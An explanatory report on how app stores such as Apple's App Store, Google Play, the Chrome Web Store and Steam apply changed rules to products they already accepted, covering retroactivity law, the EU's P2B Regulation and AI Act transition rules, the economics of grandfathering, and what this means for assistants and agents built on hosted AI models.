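# How app stores apply new rules to existing products, and what this shows for AI model stores

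## How app stores and model stores control what others build

uBlock Origin is a browser extension, a small program that runs inside a web browser, and its job is to block advertisements, trackers and malicious sites. It had more than 40 million users on Chrome, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin*, and Google had accepted it under Manifest V2, an older technical standard for extensions. In January 2022 the Chrome Web Store stopped taking new public extensions of that kind, as Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* records, so a newcomer with identical code would have got a refusal. uBlock Origin's listing stayed up until 31 August 2026, when Google removed the last of them.

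An app store is a service through which outside developers distribute software to the users of a phone, browser or computer, and its owner decides what gets in. Owners often change their rules, and each time they do, the store already contains apps, extensions and games that they accepted under the old ones. AI labs are now in a similar position. Outside firms and hobbyists build assistants and agents on the labs' models, and the labs revise the terms for using those models.

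### The four stores

Apple's App Store, the main source of software for iPhones, held 2,172,472 apps according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Human reviewers check every new app and update, helped by software that flags suspicious patterns. In 2025, Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions and rejected more than 2 million. Nearly 800,000 of those rejections were of updates, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Most of these updates were to products Apple had previously approved.

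Google Play does the same job for Android phones. Google says it blocked more than 1.75 million apps that broke its policies in 2025. It runs over 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes, uses human reviewers alongside its generative AI models, and keeps checking apps after publication.

The Chrome Web Store, also run by Google, has a large number of existing browser extensions, though estimates of the total vary. ExtensionAuditor, which scans extensions for security teams, counts 294,050 active ones and another 225,677 that are no longer in the store. SlashGear's *Are Google Chrome Extensions Safe?* cites a Google figure of over 250,000, and *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) puts the number at up to 180,000.

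Steam, Valve's shop for computer games, had a lifetime catalogue of more than 131,000 games by mid-May 2026, according to Indie-Games.eu's *Steam Released Nearly 9,000 New Games in Just Five Months of 2026* (2026). Its review is more hands-on and narrower in aim. Valve's *Review Process* describes how a reviewer installs the game on a freshly wiped machine, plays it, and checks whether it matches its store page.

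### One product, from submission to suspension

Google has documented the life of a Chrome extension in unusual detail, so an extension is the easiest product to follow. Suppose a developer uploads a package (one file containing the extension's code and images) for an extension that summarises web pages. Automated tests immediately check that it installs on every platform Chrome supports (Bay, *Chrome Web Store updates*, 2026). According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, every submission then goes through the same review system, regardless of the developer's record or the extension's number of users. Software examines every submission, and a person also reviews some, especially those that request sensitive permissions (Google, *Check on your review status*). A summariser has to read whatever page its user has open, so it will probably request broad access and take longer to review.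 Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks.

If the extension passes, the listing goes live, people install it, and their copies can update to each new version that Google approves.

When Google Play's reviewers reject an update, the published version stays in the store unchanged, and users aren't told. But a violation in the update may lead Google to review the published version again, which can lead to its removal. A developer whose old product may not comply with the rules therefore has some reason not to update it, even though the store wants bugs fixed.

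Leaving the extension unchanged doesn't protect the developer either. Google periodically reviews published extensions, partly because its policies change and it wants older items to meet the current ones. In July 2026, Google announced that an extension may collect only the data strictly necessary for its disclosed purpose, with enforcement from 1 August (Walton, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, 2026). If the summariser also logs the sites its users visit, and doesn't need the log to write summaries, it now breaches the policy even though its code hasn't changed.

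Google's response depends on how serious the reviewer thinks the breach is. For a minor breach, Google emails the developer a warning and typically allows 7 to 30 days for a fix. For a more serious one, it immediately removes the extension from the store and tells the developer why. The developer can usually get the extension reinstated by submitting a corrected version. If the developer doesn't submit one within several weeks, Chrome disables the extension on users' machines and tells them about the violation, but they can turn it back on. If the extension is malware, Chrome permanently disables every copy, and Google withholds the details from the developer and may suspend the account.

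Ordinarily, the people who rely on the extension get no notice during the warning period or at the takedown.

### The points of control

Every store owner can act at roughly the same points, but these points differ greatly in how much they affect products already in the store.

Refusing new products does not affect existing ones. Bay writes that when Google capped the number of extensions per publisher in August 2026, with a default of two, it left everything already published in place and set each publisher's limit no lower than its current count. Often, though, a store applies a rule to new products first and to existing ones later. Google's *Policy Deadlines* lists a rule for personal-loan apps in Thailand that applied to new apps on the day it was announced, 28 January 2026, and to existing ones from 4 March.

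A store can apply a new rule to an existing product by refusing updates that don't comply. Apple's *Upcoming Requirements* states that since 28 April 2026, developers uploading an iPhone app must have built it with the tools for iOS 26. The requirement doesn't affect an app whose developer uploads nothing. This method also depends on the store checking updates. Valve has told developers that they may update an approved game as often as they need without another review, so the method is much weaker on Steam.

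The next lever is hiding or delisting an app. Google Play's milder measure is "limited visibility", which makes an app harder to discover but keeps it available to anyone with a direct link. Suspension is more severe: the app disappears from the store, and people who still have it can no longer buy anything inside it. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, including 72,271 in a continuing clean-up of outdated apps, so an app that is never updated may eventually be removed there too. The European Union requires developers to declare and verify whether they are trading as a business (their "trader status"). Apple first enforced this by refusing updates to EU apps without trader status from October 2024, then by removing them from its EU stores from February 2025.

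Delisting ends new sales, but buyers usually keep what they bought. According to MakeUseOf, a game delisted from Steam stays in its owners' libraries in most cases. In *Removing a product from Steam*, Valve tells developers who want to withdraw a game that its biggest priority is treating customers fairly.

To disable copies people have already installed, a company needs control of the software those copies run on. Apple controls iOS, which since version 11 has not launched older 32-bit apps, even those still on a phone. Google controls Chrome, and used it to disable Manifest V2 extensions in July 2025, a year before it removed their listings from the Chrome Web Store.

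The last lever is closing the developer's account. Apple closed 193,035 accounts in 2025, all but 333 of them for fraud, and reinstated 499 after appeals. This is the least precise lever because it targets the developer rather than a single product. Under Google's *Enforcement Process*, when Google closes a Play account, it removes all of that developer's apps, including any that broke no rule, and permanently suspends related accounts.

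### What people build on AI models

A hosted model runs on the lab's own computers. Users and other firms' programs send it text over the internet and get an answer back, but nobody outside the lab has a copy. A firm that wants the model in its own website or product connects through an API, an interface for programs. This report calls anyone who makes a product on a lab's model a "builder", whether a hobbyist or a bank.

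The simplest thing to build is a custom assistant. OpenAI calls its custom assistants GPTs, and its *GPTs in ChatGPT* describes them as versions of ChatGPT configured for a specific purpose. The builder writes instructions, such as "you help tenants understand their leases", and chooses which tools the assistant may use, such as web search. The builder can also upload reference files. Building a GPT takes no code, and it works only inside ChatGPT.

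An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools to do things such as run a program, fill in a form or send a message, and checking the result of each step before choosing the next. Some custom assistants are close to being agents, since a GPT can use outside services. The difference between answering and acting matters for rules because a misbehaving agent has already done something by the time anyone reads the transcript.

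Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples that the builder supplies, such as a few thousand of a firm's past customer replies, until it produces similar output. Unlike instructions, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine what the model does. With a hosted model, the altered version normally stays on the lab's servers, so the builder cannot take away what it paid for.

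With open weights, by contrast, the model's developer publishes the weights as files that anyone can download, run on their own machines and fine-tune without asking permission.

A model store lists AI models or assistants made by outside builders. OpenAI's GPT Store lists custom assistants, though OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs and move their creators to plugins. Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, lists files to download. Most building on AI happens outside such stores, through a direct contract with a lab, which then has a store owner's powers without running a public listing. It can decline a customer, refuse a single request, withdraw a model or close the account. The lab doesn't need a separate way to reach installed copies, because a hosted product stops working when the server stops responding. These powers don't let a lab stop someone from running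 open weights they have already downloaded.

### A fixed package and a moving one

App-store reviewers test the same file that customers get, and Apple and Google also review each new version. Apps change often (the App Store delivers about 46.6 billion automatic updates in an average week), but they change in steps that reviewers can inspect.

A custom assistant on a hosted model has no equivalent of an app's file. Its behaviour depends on both the builder's instructions and the underlying model, which the lab chooses. OpenAI says that when a model is no longer available, it automatically switches GPTs to "a similar current model". The assistant may then refuse a question it used to answer, or answer one it used to refuse, even though the builder has changed nothing. Earlier tests used a different model, so their results may no longer hold.

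Apps can also change after approval, because many of them fetch their content from a server. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for this kind of bait and switch, including apps presented as puzzle games and calculators that developers had altered for financial fraud. In those cases the developer made the change, and Apple could punish the developer for it. When a lab replaces a model, the lab both changes the product and writes the rules, and whoever built on the model answers to users for the result.

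Valve faces a version of the problem with games that use AI to generate text or pictures during play, because a reviewer cannot see in advance everything such a game might produce. Valve therefore asks developers what guardrails will keep the AI from producing illegal content, as its *Content Survey* explains. It does not currently accept adult sexual content generated live. A lab checking an assistant or agent cannot see every output in advance either, so much of its review also has to cover the precautions around the product.

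Open weights bring back software as a fixed package. A downloaded model will keep behaving as it does today, and the company that owns the model can no longer change that copy.

### Why old products are the hard case

Rejecting a new product does little harm, because the developer loses some work and users lose nothing. But people depend on an existing product, and they relied on the store's approval when they made their plans. ExtensionAuditor puts the combined installs of active Chrome extensions at 4.7 billion, counting a person with ten extensions ten times. A business may have rebuilt its customer service around an AI assistant.

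A store that applies new rules only to new products may leave harmful older ones in place. ModHeader, a tool that web developers use to edit the requests their browsers send, had more than 1.6 million installations across Chrome and Microsoft's Edge when a security firm, Stripe OLT, found hidden code for collecting browsing history in the official version. Google and Microsoft removed it from their stores in July 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026). The collecting mechanism was switched off, and there was no evidence that any data had left users' machines. But an exemption for established extensions would have protected ModHeader, even though the hidden code was a concern because so many people had installed it.

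uBlock Origin is harder to judge, because the feature that Google wanted gone was the one that made it work. Manifest V2 let an extension inspect and cancel a browser's network requests as they happened. A good blocker uses that to stop trackers, and a malicious extension can use it to spy. Google justified the new standard on grounds of security and speed, and critics have disputed both, as *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. Suppose Google was right about security. Then sparing every existing extension would have left the same powers with any malicious ones already installed, and sparing only the good ones would have required Google to decide, extension by extension, whom to trust, in a store with hundreds of thousands of them.

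## What it means to apply a new rule to an old product

Google accepted uBlock Origin under one technical standard and removed it under another, so its users could fairly call the new rule retroactive. Google required the extension to stop running on Manifest V2, but didn't punish the developer for the years it had done so. People use "retroactive" both for punishing past conduct and for requiring an existing product to change, as well as for a third act, so a store owner can honestly deny doing one of them while doing another.

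### Three things called retroactive

Google's August 2026 limit on the data that Chrome extensions may collect helps distinguish them. Suppose the page summariser had, since 2024, been logging the sites its users visited, and Google's policies did not forbid this at the time.

Google could penalise past conduct, for example by closing the developer's account over the logging done in 2024, even if the developer had removed the feature before August. The developer followed the rules in force at the time and could do nothing now to avoid the penalty.

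Google could instead require compliance from now on, and remove the listing if the extension doesn't stop logging by 1 August. The developer can then keep the listing by complying, though this can be hard, as it was for uBlock Origin.

Google could also disable the extension in the browsers of people who installed it last year. Those users would lose it even though they broke no rule, and they may never have heard of the new one.

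Google responds to a serious breach by removing the product from the store and then disabling it, which doesn't penalise the logging done in 2024. Developers who complain of retroactive enforcement usually mean this kind of action, where a store acts against an existing product under a rule, or a reading of a rule, that did not apply when the store accepted it.

Some demands are harder to classify. If Google told the developer to delete the 2024 logs, the developer would have finished collecting the data long ago but would still be storing it. A duty to delete the data therefore looks like present compliance, while a duty to compensate every user for having been logged would look much more like a penalty.

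### Where the law draws the line

American courts take their test for retroactivity from *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, a 1994 Supreme Court case. Barbara Landgraf had sued her former employer over sexual harassment by a co-worker. The trial court found that the harassment had happened, but the law then in force gave her no damages for it. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allowed damages in such cases. She asked for them, but the Supreme Court refused.

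Under its two-step test, a court first asks whether the legislature clearly said how far back the statute reaches. If it did, that decides the question unless there is a constitutional objection. If it didn't, the court asks whether the new provision "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment", for instance by increasing a party's liability for past conduct. If so, the court presumes that the legislature did not intend the provision to apply to those events. The harassment was already illegal when it happened, so the 1991 Act only increased the liability for it, but that was enough to trigger the presumption.

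The Court also made clear that a law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets plans people made under the old one. One of its examples was a ban on gambling. The ban hurts a person who has already started building a casino, but it applies only to gambling that happens after it takes effect.

A developer with an app in a store is in much the same position as the casino builder. The developer spent money relying on the old rule, and the new rule may make that investment worthless, but it regulates what the store offers after the change. Under *Landgraf*'s test, the store would be applying the rule retroactively if it closed an account over the 2024 logging, but not if it required the logging to stop.

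EU law draws a similar line but more readily uses the term "retroactivity" for both sides of it. True retroactivity means applying a new rule to a situation that was over before the rule took effect. The Court of Justice held in *Racke* (1979) that legal certainty generally forbids this, except where the purpose of the measure demands it and the measure respects people's legitimate expectations. Apparent retroactivity means applying a new rule to the future effects of a situation that began under the old one. The Court said in *Licata* (1986) that this is the normal way for law to change.

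Apparent retroactivity can still be unfair in EU law. A trader may argue that the authorities created a legitimate expectation and then broke it without a transitional period. The argument often fails, because a prudent trader is supposed to foresee that rules change. But it focuses on how much warning people had and whether that gave them enough time to adapt, which is what most store disputes should focus on too.

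These doctrines bind legislatures and public authorities, so a developer who wants to hold a private company such as Apple or Valve to anything needs a contract term or a statute aimed at platforms. The doctrines also do not fit delivered copies well. A store that disables a game someone has already bought affects both a completed sale and the buyer's ongoing use of the game.

### What the stores' contracts promise

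Apple currently states in section 4 of its licence agreement with developers that new or modified requirements "will not retroactively apply to Applications already in distribution" through the App Store. In the same sentence, Apple reserves the right to remove, at any time, apps that don't comply with those requirements.

The two halves can both be true because the first concerns the developer's obligations and the second concerns distribution. An app that met the requirements when Apple accepted it does not put its developer in breach when the requirements change, and the developer has no duty to rewrite it. But Apple never promised to keep distributing the app, so it can take the app down without accusing the developer of a violation. In the terms above, Apple gives up penalties for past conduct and keeps the power to require present compliance.

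The promise gives developers some protection, since a breach would be a ground for revoking their certificates, the digital credentials that Apple requires on every app. But the protection is small, because Apple may revoke certificates at its sole discretion anyway, and section 4 expressly preserves that power. The protection also lasts only until the developer changes the app. Under section 6.1, anyone submitting an app warrants that it meets the requirements "then in effect", and developers must submit every bug fix and update. Even correcting a spelling mistake therefore brings the whole app under the current rules.

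Apple's non-retroactivity promise covers its "Program Requirements", but section 4 contains no similar promise about the other terms of the agreement. A developer who won't accept new terms loses the use of Apple's software, certificates and services. Some of Apple's terms also require updates. For example, television providers that use its Single Sign-On tool, which lets subscribers sign in to their video apps, must conform to a new specification within three months of receiving it.

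Google Play's change clause also uses the word "retroactive", but in a different sense. Under the current distribution agreement (Google, 2024), changes to the agreement "will not be retroactive". They bind new developers immediately and existing developers on a date given in the notice, at least 30 days after Google posts the change. Changes required by law take effect immediately for everyone. A developer who disagrees with a change has only one remedy under the agreement, which is to stop using Google Play.

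Google promises not to backdate a change, but it does not promise to exempt products already in the store. Once a change takes effect, the new terms cover every app the developer has there. Apple's clause begins by exempting existing apps from new requirements, but its section 4 lacks the minimum notice period that Google offers.

Most day-to-day rules are in Google's separate policies. The agreement requires products to follow these policies and lets Google remove a product that violates them "as may be updated in accordance with their terms". The 30-day minimum covers changes to the agreement itself, so the time developers have to comply with a new policy depends on the deadline Google sets for it. Existing apps had 35 days to comply with the Thai personal-loan rule.

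Google's agreement gives it one power that comes close to a penalty for past conduct. When Google removes a product for a violation, it may withhold payments due to the developer, and the clause doesn't limit this to sales made after the new rule took effect. As the clause is worded, a developer whose app sold legitimately in May and broke a new policy in June could lose the money due from May. This fits poorly with the promise about retroactivity.

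Copies that users already have get more protection, at least when the developer withdraws the app. If a developer takes an app off Google Play, existing users keep their rights to it and can normally reinstall it. But if the developer withdraws it for legal reasons such as copyright infringement, Google also deletes it from the storage that holds users' past purchases, and can ask the developer to refund anyone who bought it within the previous year. Google keeps the right to disable an app on people's devices if the app could seriously harm them or their data.

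Google periodically reviews extensions on the Chrome Web Store against its current policies, so an extension's original approval protects it very little. Developers can also get less notice than on Google Play. For the data rule, they had a month at most.

Steam is the hardest to compare because Valve's distribution agreement isn't public in the way Apple's and Google's are. Valve publishes guidance instead. Since Valve doesn't review updates to approved games, it has to go back to a game deliberately to apply a new rule to it.

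### The EU's minimum notice

In the EU, Regulation 2019/1150, usually called the Platform-to-Business or P2B Regulation, limits what these clauses can do. It protects businesses established in the EU that offer goods or services to consumers there through online platforms, and it names application stores among the platforms it covers. Its definition of terms and conditions includes any rule the platform sets unilaterally, whatever the platform calls it, so a store can't avoid the Regulation by putting a change in its "guidelines" or "policies".

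Under Article 3, a platform must notify affected businesses of a proposed change and wait at least 15 days before implementing it. The period must be longer if businesses need time to make technical or commercial adaptations. If an app store demanded a new age-verification system, for example, 15 days would be too few. The Regulation sets no number of days for such cases and requires only that the notice be reasonable and proportionate. A business may end its contract during the notice period, and any change made in breach of these rules is void.

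A business can waive the notice period without meaning to, because submitting new goods or services during the period counts as a waiver. Suppose a developer with five apps hears on 1 March that the terms will change, and submits a sixth app on 5 March. The new terms then apply at once, and since they govern the developer's whole relationship with the store, they would seem to apply to the five older apps too. Under the Regulation, submitting a new app does not waive the notice period if the period is longer than 15 days because the change requires significant technical adjustments.

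Platforms may skip the notice when a legal obligation leaves no time for it, or when they must change their terms to meet an unforeseen and imminent danger such as fraud, malware or a data breach. Google Play's exception for legal obligations is broader. It makes every legally required change effective immediately, even if a parliament announced the requirement two years earlier. Where the Regulation applies, its narrower exception should prevail.

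Article 8 forbids platforms to impose retroactive changes to their terms, except where the law requires the change or it benefits the businesses. "Retroactive" must mean backdated here, as it does in Google's Play agreement. Article 8 can't forbid applying new rules to old products, because Article 3 assumes that businesses will adapt their existing products to new terms.

The Regulation also requires a platform that restricts or suspends a single product to give the business a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement must identify the specific facts and the term the platform relies on. A platform must give 30 days' notice before ending its whole service to a business, with exceptions that include repeated breaches. The duty to give reasons is especially useful when a store changes only how it interprets a rule, because there is no new text to trigger the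 notice period for changed terms.

National regulators did little to enforce the Regulation for most of its first six years, but BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes recent enforcement. In November 2025 the Italian regulator AGCOM ordered Refurbed, an Austrian marketplace, to change its terms. At the end of January 2026 Booking amended its terms at the deadline a French regulator had set.

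### A repeal that has not happened yet

The European Commission wants to repeal the Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package it proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The repeal had not gone through by early December 2026. In June the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, reported convergence among them on this part of the package (*Guidance for further work*, 2026). On 21 October the governments agreed on a mandate for negotiating with the European Parliament, as the Dutch government told its parliament in *Raadscompromis Omnibus Digitaal oktober 2026* (2026). Four days later the European Parliament still had no position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The law firm Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

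The argument for repealing the P2B Regulation is that later laws already cover the same matters. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* explains that the proposal presents its repeals as consolidation that is not meant to withdraw protection. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands accept that parts of the Regulation overlap with other laws, but their joint *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* argues that repealing all of it would leave loopholes.

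The four governments have a point about the treatment of existing products. The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, already requires hosting services to give reasons when they remove content, so that duty would largely remain. The Act also requires platforms to inform users of significant changes to terms, but it sets no minimum notice period, so the 15-day minimum and the longer period for technical adaptation would be lost.

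Repeal is also technically awkward. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, borrows some of its definitions from the P2B Regulation. The legislative tracker BILL lists a transitional rule that would keep provisions cited by other laws in force until those laws change, or until 31 December 2032 at the latest.

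### Model stores and model APIs

Whether the P2B Regulation protects people who build on AI models depends on its definition of an intermediation service. Such a service must let businesses offer goods or services to consumers, with the aim of starting direct transactions between them, and must have a contract with those businesses.

When a bank uses a lab's API to build a customer assistant, the lab sells the bank a component. It doesn't introduce the bank to customers, who come through the bank's own website. The 15-day notice requirement therefore doesn't apply, and the lab can change its usage policy without notice unless its contract with the bank requires it.

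Model stores come closer to meeting the definition, but many of their builders aren't business users. A hobbyist who shares an image model on Civitai for fun isn't one, because they aren't acting in a commercial or professional capacity. A firm that lists an assistant to attract paying clients might be a business user if the store helps start a transaction between the firm and a consumer. A store in which builders sell only to other businesses falls outside the definition altogether. Coverage is therefore uneven, and largely excludes the builders with the most money at stake, who mostly work through APIs.

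### How the AI Act treats systems already on the market

The EU faced the app stores' problem on a larger scale with its AI Act of 2024, because companies were already selling systems that the Act would regulate. Article 111 addresses this problem, and the EU amended that article in a regulation of 8 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together.

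| Existing system | On the market before | What Article 111 requires |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030 in any case |
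| Components of the EU's own large IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output by 2 December 2026 |

The Act also has no exemption for existing systems from its list of prohibited practices. The 2026 amendment added two practices to the list, covering AI that produces intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions applied from 2 December 2026, including to systems already on the market.

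The legislators chose grandfathering for high-risk systems, although the amendment's preamble uses the term "grace period". The exemption for a private company's hiring tool has no end date. It depends on when the first unit of that type and model lawfully reached the market. The company may keep selling units with no additional obligations as long as the design stays the same.

The amendment also made the exempt group much bigger. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026, but it became later when the EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 is now exempt, but under the original text it would have had to comply from the start.

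The EU's marking rule applies to existing AI generators but mostly exempts what they had already produced. Generators that were on the market before August 2026 had four extra months to start marking their output. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, pictures and text that entered circulation before 2 August need no marks, although the Commission recommends adding them where technically feasible.

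Apple and the AI Act both end an old product's exemption when the product changes, but they differ on how large the change must be. Any update brings an iPhone app under current requirements. A high-risk AI system loses its exemption only after a significant change in design, so its provider can fix bugs without starting a full conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. This higher threshold gives providers less reason to leave old software unrepaired, but it also requires someone to decide which changes are significant.

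It will often be hard to tell whether an AI system has changed significantly. For example, a lab might retire the hosted model that a hiring tool runs on and move the tool to a newer one, while the tool's provider changes nothing. The 2024 preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, but an exempt system never had that assessment.

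## Grandfathering: leaving existing products under the old rule

Grandfathering means leaving existing products under an old rule, as the AI Act does with its lasting exemption for hiring tools already on sale. The word comes from clauses that several Southern US states adopted around 1900. These excused a man from new voting tests if his forefathers could vote before a date in the 1860s, which exempted white men and almost no black men.

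A permanent exemption keeps a product under the old rule for as long as it exists. A conditional exemption lasts until a set event, usually the developer's next update. Under a partial exemption, the store applies the new rule only for some purposes or to some people, for example by hiding the product from new users while existing users keep it.

### When an exemption saves more than it costs

The legal economist Steven Shavell (2008) argues for exemption in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* with the example of a factory whose smoke scrubber met the pollution rules when the owner installed it. A cheaper and cleaner scrubber then comes on the market, and anyone building a new factory should have to install it. If the old factory had to comply too, its owner would have to buy the new scrubber and remove the old one, and the public would gain only the difference in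 pollution between the two.

Suppose a store wants every app to encrypt the passwords it keeps, and encryption prevents $50,000 of harm per app. Adding it costs $20,000 for a new app, whose developer can plan for it, but $80,000 for an existing app, whose developer must rewrite the way the app stores data and convert every user's records. Requiring encryption therefore produces a net gain of $30,000 for each new app and a net loss of $30,000 for each existing one, so the store should apply the rule to new apps and exempt existing ones. If a wave of thefts then shows that encryption prevents $120,000 of harm per app, requiring it in an existing app produces a net gain of $40,000, and the store should end the exemption.

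The benefit of requiring encryption is the extra harm it prevents. If the old app already has a weaker lock that prevents 60 of the 120 in harm, encryption prevents only the other 60 at a cost of 80, so exempting the app is again the better choice.

Shavell's full test is that an owner should keep the old precaution when

C + T − S − M > (p₀ − p₁) × H

C is the price of the new precaution, T the extra cost of switching, S what the owner can get for the old equipment, and M the upkeep saved by scrapping it. H is the size of the harm, and p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities under the old and new precautions. In one of Shavell's examples, the old device leaves a 7 percent risk of a $700,000 loss, and a new one costing $20,000 would cut the risk to 5 percent. The new device would reduce the expected loss by only $14,000, so the owner should keep the old one.

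This reasoning applies only to precautions that last, such as equipment or the design of an app. It doesn't justify exempting anyone from a rule about continuing effort, such as how often to inspect a tank for leaks, because the effort costs an old firm as much as a new one.

Where an authority can't tell old participants from new ones, Shavell thinks it may be best to leave the rule alone for a while. In the password example, with harm of 50, a single rule for all apps would be worthwhile only if new apps outnumbered old ones. Stores can rarely justify waiting on these grounds, since they know when they accepted each product.

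### What developers do when they expect an exemption

Louis Kaplow had argued against this kind of relief two decades earlier, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He treated a change in the law as an uncertainty that investors face, like a change in the market, and thought that markets would generally handle it better than government relief would. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) later compared legal change to flooding. People who expect the government to cover their flood losses build too much on flood plains, and a firm that expects relief if its product turns out to be dangerous makes too much of it.

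The password example also illustrates this. Suppose a developer could spend an extra 5 at the start to keep password storage separate from the rest of the code, which would cut the later cost of encryption from 80 to 30. There is an even chance that thefts will become a problem and the store will adopt the rule.

If the store exempts no apps, the developer's expected cost is 40 without the flexible design (half of 80) and 20 with it (5 plus half of 30), so the developer pays for the flexible design. If the store will exempt existing apps, the developer has no reason to spend the 5. Users then bear an expected harm of 25, which the developer could have prevented at an expected cost of 20.

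But once the developer has built the inflexible app, exempting it costs 50, while forcing the change costs 80. A store that wants developers to plan ahead would have to refuse an exemption that looks sensible at the time. If developers expect the store to give in, the threat of enforcement won't make them plan ahead. Much of Kaplow's analysis assumes that people know the transition policy in advance and that the government sticks to it.

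Shavell answers that Kaplow's objection holds where firms pay for the harm they cause, but mostly fails where a regulator sets the standard. The regulator can require the flexible design from the beginning, so grandfathering can't distort the firm's choice of design. In Shavell's model, the best initial standard is even stricter than the first period's risk alone would justify, because the precaution will last beyond that period.

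I find this less convincing for app stores than for factories. Shavell concedes that regulation doesn't effectively control everything that affects risk, and stores control very little of how developers organise their code. Kaplow's objection therefore has some force here.

He is less convincing when he expects people to protect themselves through insurance or by spreading their investments. *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (Shavell, 2014) argues that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable because a change causes losses to many people at once. A developer whose income comes from one app can't spread the risk either. Shavell's remedy is to make the new rule milder than it would otherwise be.

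Besides opposing exemptions, Kaplow thought that applying a good new rule to past conduct might be warranted, as Adler notes in *Legal Transitions*. Kaplow's later paper limits this to harm that existed all along. If collecting browsing histories was always harmful, a developer who feared a later penalty would have collected less. If the data became dangerous only because of a new technology, a penalty for the earlier years would discourage conduct that was harmless at the time.

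Exemptions also affect competition. The exempt app's developer saves 80, while every newcomer has to spend 20 to enter the market. Kaplow notes that a ban applying only to new manufacturers can leave existing ones better off than before, and Shavell suspects that lobbying by incumbents explains some grandfathering, "and perhaps too much."

Developers may also rush to submit apps before a new rule takes effect. If a store announces in January that apps submitted from March must encrypt passwords, a developer can submit a rough version in February to claim the exemption. Stores can largely prevent this by ending the exemption when the app is next updated, since a rough version is of little use until the developer improves it.

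### Exempt until the next upload

Apple uses this kind of conditional exemption for its technical requirements, including the minimum version of its programming tools that developers must use for any upload. Apple has raised this minimum every April since 2022, so a developer who last uploaded an app in 2021 has skipped five increases and must meet the latest minimum at the next upload.

When Apple introduced its new age-rating system, it recalculated the ratings of all existing apps itself, which required nothing from developers. It also asked developers to answer new questions about each app by 31 January 2026. Those who didn't answer kept their listings but could not submit updates.

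In the post *Apple's age rating deadline* on Apple's developer forum, a developer confused by Apple's reminder email asked whether an app would be locked for good after 31 January or only until its developer answered the questions. Apple's public notice warns of "an interruption" to updates, which suggests that answering late would unlock the app.

The trouble with this kind of exemption is that security fixes are updates too. Suppose a developer last uploaded an app in November 2020, and discovers in December 2026 that it leaks passwords. The fix is one line of code. Before Apple will publish it, the developer must:

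- rebuild the app with the current tools, which may break other parts of it
- describe the app's privacy practices, which Apple has required since December 2020
- let users delete their accounts from inside the app, if they can create them there (since June 2022)
- give an approved reason for each use of certain system functions (since May 2024)
- answer the age-rating questions
- make iOS 13 the oldest version the app supports (since September 2026), so anyone still on iOS 12 won't get the fix

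The work needed to meet the technical requirements is unrelated to the leak. Since 2020 Apple has not held up bug fixes over most violations of its review guidelines, but that doesn't help a developer whose upload fails those requirements. A developer who earns little from the app may well leave the leak unfixed.

Shavell describes the same problem with factories. If a factory loses its exemption when its owner spends too much on alterations, the owner may decide against building a staff cafeteria that would benefit everyone. Shavell still sees some sense in such rules, because alterations often make compliance cheaper. Replacing a scrubber, for example, costs less when production has already stopped for building work. Similarly, a developer who is rewriting an app can move to the new tools with little extra work.

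A one-line fix gives the developer no such saving. American zoning rules often set a threshold for this, so an old building loses its exemption only if the alterations cost more than, say, half its value. Apple's technical requirements have no threshold. A store can't easily see what a developer spent on an update, but it can compare the new package with the old one, so it could let very small fixes through under the old requirements.

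### Exempt for existing users

Google Play uses a partial exemption for apps written for old versions of Android. Every Android app declares a target API level, a number identifying the version of Android the developer built it for. Google applies some new restrictions only to apps that declare a recent enough level, so an app with an older target avoids them even on a new phone. From Android 12, for example, users can limit an app to their approximate location, but only if the app targets Android 12 or later.

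Google already refused new apps and updates that targeted a version of Android more than a year behind the latest major one. In *Expanding Play's Target Level API Requirements to Strengthen User Security*, Vitaldevara (2022) announced a rule for existing apps too. From 1 November 2022, Google Play would hide an app from new users if its target was more than two years behind and their phones ran a newer version of Android than that target.

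Google has applied the following minimum levels since 31 August 2026:

| Type of device | New apps and updates | Existing apps, to reach all new users |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | Android 16 (level 36) | Android 15 (level 35) |
| Watches (Wear OS) | Android 15 (level 35) | Android 14 (level 34) |
| Televisions | Android 14 (level 34) | Android 13 (level 33) |
| Cars running Android Automotive | Android 15 (level 35) | Android 12L (level 32) |
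| Headsets (Android XR) | Android 14 (level 34) | Android 14 (level 34) |

Developers who needed more time could ask for an extension to 1 November 2026, which has now passed. Private apps that an organisation distributes only to its own people are permanently exempt.

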